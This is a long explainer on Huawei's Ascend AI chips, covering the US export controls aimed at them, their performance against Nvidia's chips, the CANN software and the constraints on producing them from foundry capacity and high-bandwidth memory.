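# Huawei's Ascend AI chips, US export controls and China's computing power

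## Huawei, its AI chips and the US rules against it

Huawei Technologies is a Chinese company, based in Shenzhen, that makes telecoms network equipment, smartphones and artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Its chip arm, HiSilicon, designs the AI chips, which Huawei sells under the name Ascend. The first, the Ascend 310, came out in 2018 and is a small chip for running AI models in devices such as cameras. The much larger Ascend 910, for data centres, followed in 2019. The current family is the Ascend 950, and Huawei plans to sell its successor, the 960, in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

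US sanctions hurt Huawei badly, but not permanently. Its reported revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, then recovered to 862 billion in 2024, when it spent about 180 billion yuan on research and development. Huawei's main early statement on AI safety is its 2018 *AI Security White Paper*, which describes attacks such as poisoned training data and stolen models and proposes layers of defence. The paper focuses on attackers and unreliable models rather than models that escape human control.

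### What goes into an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that people use the word "chip" loosely. The word can mean a die, which is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, or the finished package, which may hold several dies. Counts of AI chips normally refer to packages, so an Ascend 910C counts as one chip even though it contains two compute dies.

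HiSilicon designs the chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The two foundries that matter for Huawei are TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in mainland China. Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, in nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors, so the same area of silicon can do more arithmetic. To print the transistors, foundries need lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer.

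A compute die also needs a constant supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory dies placed right beside the compute die and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. How much the memory matters depends on the task. Training, which builds a model, needs a great deal of arithmetic. Inference, which runs the finished model, has two stages. The chip first reads the prompt (prefill), which also takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece (decode). During decode, it reads the model's parameters from memory again and again, so a chip with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

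A government that wants to limit Huawei's output can therefore target the foundry, the machines inside it, or the memory. The United States has targeted all three, roughly in that order, and it wrote most of the later rules to close a gap in an earlier one.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, put Huawei on its Entity List on 16 May 2019. The list names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites as an example of its grounds a 13-count indictment in New York, which accused Huawei of knowingly supplying US goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence and deceiving the authorities about it. None of the stated grounds concerned AI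 or chips. BIS also listed 68 of Huawei's foreign affiliates, including HiSilicon, reasoning that Huawei would otherwise buy through them. It applied a presumption of denial to all of them, which meant that licence applicants should expect a refusal.

The listing covered only items "subject to" the US Export Administration Regulations, which in practice meant American goods and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. This left a large gap, because a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan to a HiSilicon design could fall outside that definition. TSMC went on supplying Huawei for another year.

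BIS closed this route on 15 May 2020 with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology. The text in the Federal Register (2020) is dense, but one can follow the logic from an American laboratory to a Huawei warehouse:

1. A US company develops controlled technology or software for, say, a machine that etches silicon.
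2. A toolmaker uses it to build the machine, in the United States or anywhere else. The machine is now a "direct product" of US technology.
3. TSMC installs the machine in Taiwan. If the machine is essential to making the chip to its specification, it counts as a "major component" of the plant. BIS includes testing equipment in this.
4. HiSilicon sends TSMC a design and TSMC makes the chip. The chip may contain nothing American. It nevertheless falls under US regulations, because it came out of such a plant and from the design of a company on the list.
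5. TSMC needs a US licence to send the chip to Huawei.

Under a second branch, if HiSilicon used US design software to draw the circuit, the design file also fell under the regulations, wherever HiSilicon's engineers worked.

TSMC complied at once. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reports that its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors it had taken no new Huawei orders since 15 May and would ship nothing to the company after 14 September, when the grace period for chips already in production ended. Complying was expensive, because Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer and had accounted for 14% of its sales in 2019. The rule gives the US this much leverage over TSMC because the foundry cannot do without American tools and customers.

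The May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy a similar chip designed by another company, even if the same foundry made it on the same machines. Commenters pointed this out, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the design condition in August. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), in force from 17 August, requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that the item will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the deal in any role, including as the end user. The rule also covers wafers, finished or not, so Huawei cannot take half-made chips and have them completed elsewhere.

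An industry association asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as the 28, 65 and 130 nanometre nodes. BIS refused, but it agreed to consider licences case by case for items that could support only telecoms equipment below the 5G level. This helped Huawei's phone and network businesses somewhat but did not help Ascend.

The rules still had two other weaknesses. One was that they depended on the foundry's "knowledge". A foundry sees the design and the customer's name, but the customer may be buying for someone else. In October 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another client had ended up with Huawei (Fortune, *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024). By its own account, TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier.

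The rule also relies on the threat of punishment. SMIC was the obvious substitute for TSMC, and to the extent that its plants run on machines that contain US technology, it needs the same licence to make Ascend chips. But a Chinese foundry backed by Beijing has much less reason than TSMC to worry about not having a US licence. The United States could still deny SMIC the machines.

### Tools, memory and checks on foundries

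On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule that applies to China as a whole rather than to Huawei. The grounds also differed from those for the earlier restrictions on Huawei. The new rule covers advanced chips because they support China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its surveillance of its own citizens.

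BIS requires a licence to send specified chipmaking tools to China. It also requires one for any item subject to US export regulations, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it will help to make chips at a Chinese plant that produces advanced ones. For processors, "advanced" means roughly the 16/14 nanometre node or below. An exporter who cannot tell whether the plant makes such chips may also need a licence.

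The most unusual control applies to US citizens and companies, who need a licence to ship or service equipment for advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment is wholly foreign. An American engineer, for example, cannot repair a Japanese machine on SMIC's most advanced production line without a licence. Under all these controls, BIS presumes it will deny licence applications, except those for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries, which it considers case by case.

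This was a unilateral control, and the United States does not make the most important machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the most advanced nodes, and the Dutch government had already kept those out of China. ASML and its Japanese rivals also make the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each introduced their own licence requirements, and the Dutch rules covered the better DUV models.

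These controls limit what SMIC can buy but don't affect the machines it already has. A foundry can also make DUV machines print finer features by printing one layer in several passes, though this lowers throughput and raises cost. Epoch AI expects SMIC to be limited this way to the equivalent of a 5 nanometre process until at least the end of the decade. That would be a serious handicap, but the process would still be far more advanced than the 16/14 nanometre limit BIS had aimed for.

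The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the tool controls in October 2023 and again on 2 December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) cites substantial public evidence that China had responded to the earlier rules by building more plants and funding its own toolmakers. In the second extension, BIS applied the approach of its 2020 Huawei rule to chipmaking tools. A tool built by a foreign company can now fall under US control if it incorporates US technology or contains essential parts, such as chips, that nobody could produce without it. This rule applies to particular Chinese companies that BIS has marked on the Entity List.

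The same rule introduced the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS reasoned that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and speed, so restricting HBM also restricts the AI chips built around it. Almost all of the world's HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The Straits Times lists all three among the suppliers whose latest AI memory Chinese chipmakers can no longer buy. The HBM control is arguably the best targeted of the rules, since China produced little HBM itself at the time and Epoch AI now regards memory as the tightest limit on Huawei's output.

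The HBM provisions came late. Companies did not have to comply until 31 December 2024, and by then Huawei had stockpiled Samsung memory. BIS can also do little directly about HBM that Chinese companies make themselves, except deny them the tools to make it.

In January 2025 BIS again targeted disguised customers, this time with a foundry due diligence rule. Foundries, and the companies that package and test chips, must now presume that an advanced processor they handle is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The presumption does not apply if BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer. Otherwise the foundry or packager has to rebut it in one of a few set ways, which BIS narrowed in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

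If this rule had been in force earlier, TSMC could not have relied on an unfamiliar customer's word about what its chips were for. But the rule came too late to recover the dies Huawei already had, and it does little to restrict SMIC, which knows it is making chips for Huawei.

### The guidance on using Ascend chips

All of these rules concern the making of chips. On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed their use in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which interprets an existing provision of the regulations and creates no new control. The provision works a little like the law on stolen goods. If someone has broken the export rules in connection with an item, nobody else who knows of the violation may buy, sell, finance, store, transport, service or use that item.

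To apply this to Ascend, BIS has to show that a breach probably occurred, which it infers from the chip itself. A chip from a Chinese designer that exceeds the US performance threshold was very likely designed with US software, made on machines derived from US technology, or both, so it is likely to fall under US regulations. If it does, somebody probably needed a licence at up to three points: when the designer sent the design files to the foundry, when the foundry sent back the finished chips, and whenever a company with the relevant mark on the Entity List took part in the deal. Huawei has that mark, so the third requirement almost always applies to Ascend. Unless BIS issued those licences, production of the chip likely involved at least one violation, which also creates a problem for everyone who deals with the chip afterwards.

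BIS named three chips to which it applies this presumption, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It did not name the original Ascend 910, which Huawei bought legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* notes, so there was no earlier violation that would make using the chip a violation too.

The penalties include fines, loss of export privileges and prison. BIS exempts those who obtain a chip solely to analyse what it can do, for instance by taking it apart. Buyers who want to follow the guidance are supposed to ask the supplier to confirm that the licences exist, but a supplier of Ascend chips is unlikely to be able to do so.

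This is a presumption, not a finding. BIS writes of a "high probability" that someone needed a licence, and gives no evidence about any particular batch of chips. The prohibition also depends on knowledge, but by publishing the list BIS made it much harder for a buyer to claim ignorance. I suspect that was a good part of the purpose.

 that was presumably a good part of the purpose.

The announcement of the guidance caused more trouble than the guidance did. In its first press statement, the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. By the following week the department had reworded the statement, as The Japan Times reported, and China had accused the Trump administration of undermining the trade talks the two countries had just held in Geneva. The version now online, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce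 Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), mentions only alerting industry to "the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, "including specific Huawei Ascend chips".

The legal position changed less than the tone. The guidance still includes the presumption, names the three chips and warns of prison, and it does not limit the prohibition to Americans. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that the guidance amounts to a ban for US and non-US persons alike, and that none of the usual licence exceptions for advanced computing applies.

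The guidance probably has little direct force inside China, since a Chinese company that runs Ascend chips in a Chinese data centre is largely out of BIS's reach. The risk is greater for a Chinese company with a large American business, a bank that finances a data centre, or a foreign operator that also wants to buy from Nvidia. Huawei has been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and buyers there would have to weigh this risk. Choosing a newer model would not remove it. BIS described its list of three chips as illustrative, so the same reasoning applies to an Ascend 950 that exceeds the performance threshold.

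## How well the chips, systems and software perform

The export rules work only if they keep Huawei's chips slow or scarce. Judging their speed means looking at how fast one chip is on paper, how fast many chips are when networked into one machine, and how much of that speed a real AI model gets. Huawei is weakest on the single chip and most competitive on the networked machine. The speed of real models depends heavily on software, and there is little public evidence on this.

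Many comparisons of AI chips are flawed because they mix number formats. A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits (FP16, FP8 and FP4). Halving the bits usually at least doubles the arithmetic speed but makes the numbers less precise. Developers mostly train models in 16 or 8 bits and use 4 bits mainly to run them, so comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's FP16 speed is meaningless.

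Counting dies as chips is another common error. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) fairly describes the 910C as two 910B chips in one package, but counting shipments that way doubles the total. Nvidia has added to the confusion by announcing its Rubin rack as the NVL144, which counts dies, then renaming it the NVL72, which counts packages.

Reporters also sometimes mistake announcements for shipments. Huawei announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD in September 2025 for launch in the fourth quarter of 2026, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported at the time. But ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) says that Huawei rolled out the system, which has up to 8,192 chips, late in 2025. A year after the announcement, Huawei said that Ascend 950 systems had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls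 the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Its cloud arm planned to sell access to them in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

### One chip on paper

Chipmakers state speed in PFLOPS, or thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. The figures below exclude the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros.

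| Chip | Peak speed, PFLOPS | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 0.31 (FP16) | 80 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 910B | about 0.38 (FP16) | 64 | about 1.6 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 0.99 (FP16), 1.98 (FP8) | 80 | 3.35 |
| Ascend 910C | about 0.75 (FP16), 1.5 (INT8) | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 (FP8), 2 (FP4) | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 (FP8), 2 (FP4) | 144 | 4 |
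| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 4.5 (FP8), 13.5 (FP4) | 288 | 8 |

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the 910C's output both per second and per unit of arithmetic speed. Dividing the first figure by the second puts the chip's speed at about 1.5 PFLOPS at INT8, a format for 8-bit whole numbers. Half of that is a reasonable estimate for FP16. The 910B has one such die instead of two, so its speed should be about half the 910C's in each format.

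On these numbers, the 950 does less 8-bit arithmetic than the 910C it replaces. It has hardware for FP8 and FP4, which the 910C lacks, but it contains much less silicon. Epoch AI estimates that its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason for the smaller dies is yield, the share of dies that work. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950, and SMIC's process is less mature.

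A single defect can ruin a die, so yield falls exponentially with area, roughly as e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 square millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, about 35% of 400 square millimetre dies would work, but only 18% of 665 square millimetre dies. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get over three times as many working dies per wafer at the smaller size.

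The Ascend 950 comes in two versions because fast memory is scarce. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei has presented the 950PR's memory as its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI doubts this, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The memory is more likely something close to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower and which Chinese companies could already make in quantity.

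If a model must read 40 GB of parameters for every token (a word or part of one) it writes, memory running at 4 TB/s limits it to 100 tokens a second for one user, and memory running at 1.6 TB/s limits it to 40. Serving many users with each pass through the parameters helps, but the slower memory remains a handicap. Memory speed matters much less in prefill, so Huawei sells the 950PR for that and reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which it aims at decode and training.

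The 950 has about half the H100's FP8 speed, though the H100 came out four years earlier. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 at FP4, the format that suits Nvidia best. At FP8, it is 4.5 times as fast. The gap is also smaller per dollar. Assuming prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, Epoch AI finds that the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times, so it may no longer match Nvidia on bandwidth per dollar.

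### The gap in 2027

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to be roughly 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's by 2027. It does not show the calculation, but the figure matches the ratio between Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 PFLOPS, and Huawei's Ascend 950, at 2 PFLOPS, both at FP4. If Epoch used those numbers, it compared Nvidia's next chip with Huawei's current one. That was reasonable while Huawei planned to launch the Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027, because most of the chips it sold that year would have been older models.

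In September 2026 Huawei brought the launch dates forward. Its rotating chairman, David Wang, said the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, lists the 960DT with 4 PFLOPS at FP4, 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth.

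Those figures come from The Register, and *Ascend 910*, a set of online notes, questions where The Register got them. The speed at least looks right, because Huawei claims 16,000 PFLOPS at FP4 for a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s, or just under 4 PFLOPS each. If the 960DT arrives on time, the gap to Rubin falls by half, to 8.75 times.

Huawei now promises 8 PFLOPS at FP4 from the 960PR, double what observers expected (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*). That would cut the gap with Rubin to about 4.4 times, but only for 4-bit work that needs little memory bandwidth. The chip's FP8 speed is still 2 PFLOPS, and its memory bandwidth is 2.4 TB/s, compared with Rubin's 22 TB/s.

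The Ascend 960PR would shorten Huawei's lag behind Nvidia, measured by FP4 speed, from about four years to around three. Epoch AI expected the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Huawei's roadmap at the time gave the 970 a speed of 8 PFLOPS at FP4, which the 960PR is now due to reach about a year earlier.

The rest of the roadmap has changed in the same way. For the 970, Huawei has raised its FP4 target from 8 to 14 PFLOPS and lowered its FP8 target from 4 to 3.6. The change should help people who run models more than people who train them. The roadmap is still a plan, and Huawei has yet to show that it can make these chips in volume.

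### Linking chips together

Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by using more of them. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones, but that clusters could make up for it. Eric Xu, another Huawei leader, made much the same argument that September, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*.

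Huawei's main Ascend system so far is the CloudMatrix 384, a "supernode" in which a fast network joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Its natural rival is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 chips in one rack. In 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated how much power each system uses.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips × FP16 speed of each | 384 × 0.75 PFLOPS | 72 × 2.5 PFLOPS |
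| Total FP16 speed | about 290 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |
| Total power | about 559 kW | about 145 kW |
| Power per PFLOPS | about 1.9 kW | about 0.8 kW |

Huawei's machine is about 1.6 times as fast but uses about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. China has plenty of electricity, so this is less of a problem there. The bigger drawback is probably that the machine uses more than five times as many chips, and Huawei is short of chips.

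Zuo and colleagues describe the network as "non-blocking", meaning that every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Each group of eight chips has its own switches, which connect to a second layer of switches in separate racks. Bandwidth between groups is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within a group. But each chip can send only about 0.4 TB/s, compared with 0.9 TB/s in the NVL72.

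This design can connect at most 384 chips, because each switch in the second layer has 48 ports and uses one for each group of eight chips. A larger machine needs another layer of switches. To keep full bandwidth for every chip, Huawei would have to give that layer enough links to carry all the traffic from below. That would take many more switches, cables and optical parts, which use power and sometimes fail.

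The Atlas 950 SuperPoD avoids most of that cost by giving up equal access between chips. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system of 8,192. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but traffic between distant ones passes through several shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip, which Epoch AI takes to be 1 TB/s in each direction. That is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it much more slowly. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between the two halves of the machine, a figure that would help outsiders judge how serious the problem is.

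Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, according to Converge Digest, but this compares a system of many cabinets with a single rack. Peddie notes in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super* that the Atlas 950 needs 160 cabinets to reach 16,000 PFLOPS at FP4, while Nvidia reaches 18,000 with five. Even on Epoch AI's lower performance figure for Nvidia's Rubin chips, Nvidia would need only about seven cabinets to match Huawei's system.

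The newest Ascend 960 supernode has 4,096 chips, half as many as the Atlas 950, but the same 8,000 PFLOPS at FP8. Huawei has also moved the optical parts closer to the chips. It says 5,500 of the new optical units replace 40,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

Customers do seem to be buying these systems. Huawei had deployed over 300 supernodes with more than 20 customers by September 2025, and a year later Wang said it had deployed more than 1,000 with over 370 customers. Wang did not say how many chips each one had, so these figures don't give a chip count, but if all of them were full CloudMatrix machines, they would hold at least 384,000 chips.

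### Running DeepSeek-R1

Some of the most detailed public evidence on real use comes from Huawei. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work there, ran R1, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, on a CloudMatrix 384. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In most layers, it chooses 8 of 256 small sub-networks, called experts, for each token.

The team assigned separate groups of chips to prefill and decode and kept reusable results in a shared memory pool. For decode, they spread the model across 320 dies (160 chips) so that each die held one expert. This suits a large supernode because tokens constantly travel between chips to reach their experts. They also converted the model to INT8 and report accuracy comparable to DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

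Each chip processed prompts of about 4,000 tokens at 6,688 tokens a second. It generated 1,943 tokens a second while keeping each user's wait for the next token below 50 milliseconds. With a 15-millisecond limit, output fell to 538 tokens a second.

For comparison, DeepSeek's own service runs on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Each H800 processes 4,026 input tokens a second, not counting text the system had already processed, and generates 1,850 output tokens a second.

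The decode result is believable, since the 910C and H800 have similar memory bandwidth and the Ascend has more memory. The prefill result is harder to accept at face value, because the 910C was 66% faster despite having about three quarters of the H800's arithmetic speed. I suspect much of the difference arises because Huawei tested a tuned system, whereas DeepSeek reported figures from a live service. Still, the paper is good evidence that Ascend can run a large model well when Huawei's own engineers tune it.

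### Software and training

Most customers have less help and depend on CANN, the software layer that turns a developer's code into instructions for an Ascend chip. Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, has similar parts, including drivers, a runtime that manages each job, and libraries of ready-made operations. Developers can use CANN through PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, and Zuo and colleagues call moving to CANN this way "almost friction-free".

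DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Demanding users have spent years finding faults in Nvidia's CUDA software, while Huawei's CANN has had far fewer such users. Wang put the number of monthly active developers in Huawei's AI chip ecosystem at 5,270.

Software can affect performance as much as the chip does. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. That nearly fivefold gap is in the same range as the hardware gap between the 950 and the B300. Huawei has released many parts of CANN as open source, and the 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, so code written for Nvidia chips should be easier to adapt.

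Huawei has trained its own large Pangu models on Ascend, despite the failure of R2. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports training a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips at more than 50% of their peak speed. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that would take about 80 days on chips as fast as the 910B.

Pangu Ultra MoE is larger, with 718 billion parameters, and uses 39 billion of them per token. Huawei reported training it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of peak speed. Models with many experts are harder to train efficiently because the chips spend more time exchanging data. These are Huawei's own figures, and its engineers know the hardware better than its customers do.

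In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had copied from Alibaba's Qwen model to make a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei denied this, saying it had developed the model independently and trained it on Ascend chips.

In January 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend chips. This is a more independent test than Huawei's own, but GLM-Image is far smaller than the leading language models. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other top Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia chips, then run many of their models on Chinese ones.

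That division of labour makes sense because training is more vulnerable to faults. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, and one fault can halt them all. A company running a finished model can divide its chips into smaller groups and send users elsewhere if one group fails. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. At FP8 precision, their combined peak speed would equal that of about 81,000 H100s.

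## How many chips Huawei can make

DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips equal half the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei doesn't publish production figures, so outsiders have to estimate them from the supply of parts. A finished chip needs working compute dies, memory and packaging, and Huawei can make only as many chips as the scarcest of these allows. It had plenty of dies in 2024 and 2025, mostly because it had obtained them from TSMC, but memory is now the bigger constraint.

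### The dies from TSMC

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had placed the order. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List.

By then Huawei had most of the dies it wanted. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, puts the total at more than 2.9 million. Epoch AI puts the 2024 purchases at roughly $500 million of 7 nanometre wafers. The two figures are consistent. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, each with room for about 80 dies of this size, so 2.9 million working dies would mean a yield of a little over 70%.

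TSMC's dies alone could have covered Huawei's Ascend production in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs with two. Together these chips need roughly 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages fail. The shipments are therefore poor evidence of how many dies SMIC can make, although it made some Ascend dies too. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further, suggesting that SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C.

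### What SMIC can make

Huawei's phones provide better evidence. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, and teardowns showed that SMIC had made its processor, the Kirin 9000S, on a 7 nanometre-class process. This surprised many people in Washington, because SMIC had no EUV machines. SMIC has since improved the process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a newer Kirin has denser transistors but is still much less power-efficient than foreign rivals. Epoch AI puts the density of the newer chip's process, called N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

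SMIC prints the finest lines of such a chip with DUV machines by splitting a layer's pattern across several masks, so that the lines from one pass fall between the lines from the previous one. A layer that needs four exposures takes about four times as long on the machine as a layer that needs one. The passes also have to line up to within a few nanometres, and each extra step raises the chance of ruining a die.

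Defects lower yield most for large dies. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, only 12% of dies would work if each measured 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print. Epoch AI assumed the phone chip's 70% yield for illustration, and SMIC's real yield could be quite different.

Still, the example allows a rough check on whether SMIC can make enough dies. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, the estimated size of the Ascend 950's. If 35% of them work, each wafer provides about 50 usable dies, enough for 25 chips at two dies each. Losing a fifth of those in packaging leaves 20. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would then take about 4,500 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the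 end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Even if the yield were half as high, Huawei would need no more than a fifth of that capacity.

People in the industry nevertheless complain about a shortage of foundry capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls the shortage a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC was running at 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has said that China's advanced capacity cannot meet the demand for both phone and AI chips (*华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, Huxiu, 2026).

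Phones are probably a large part of the explanation. At the yields above, one wafer gives more than 300 working phone processors or about 25 Ascend 950s, so SMIC has had good commercial reasons to favour phones. Huawei could shift wafers from phones to Ascend, but it couldn't use the extra dies without more memory.

### Huawei's own plants and stacked dies

Huawei is also trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC. Patel and colleagues describe a network of plants that they believe Huawei owns and operates. They also describe SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, which had raised $2.8 billion. They estimate that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

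They also cited reports that these plants could together out-produce SMIC by 2026. That does not seem to have happened for advanced chips, since James still described SMIC in August 2026 as China's only 7 nanometre-class foundry. The equipment spending is a reason to expect more capacity later, but it is hard to say how much of that capacity will be suitable for Ascend chips.

Huawei's long-term plan for increasing transistor density is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two stacked dies. Tiny copper pads connect the dies directly, so some signals travel a short distance between them instead of a long way across one die. Huawei is starting with the Kirin chip in its 2026 Mate 90 phone, for which it reports 54% more transistors per unit of area. It aims to match the density of a 1.4 nanometre process by 2031. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding, the 990, in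 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack dies made with a much better process.

Stacking is easier to start with phone chips, which are small and draw perhaps 10 watts, compared with hundreds for an Ascend. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of all two-die stacks will have two working dies. With 800 square millimetre dies, the share falls below 2%. Huawei could test the dies first and stack only the good ones, but it would still lose some in bonding and would have to remove the heat from both layers.

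LogicFolding also uses twice as much silicon per chip. It could make an Ascend faster and give it more computing power per unit of memory, but it would not increase the number of working dies Huawei gets from SMIC's wafers.

### Why memory became the limit

Huawei's stock of foreign HBM came mostly from Samsung. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks to China, including 7 million in the month after the US announced its memory controls in December 2024, before the compliance deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of 16 GB, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

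Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough memory for 280,000 more 910Cs, assuming that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and subtracting what it used in late 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, but calls this figure highly speculative. It inferred the smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per GB. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

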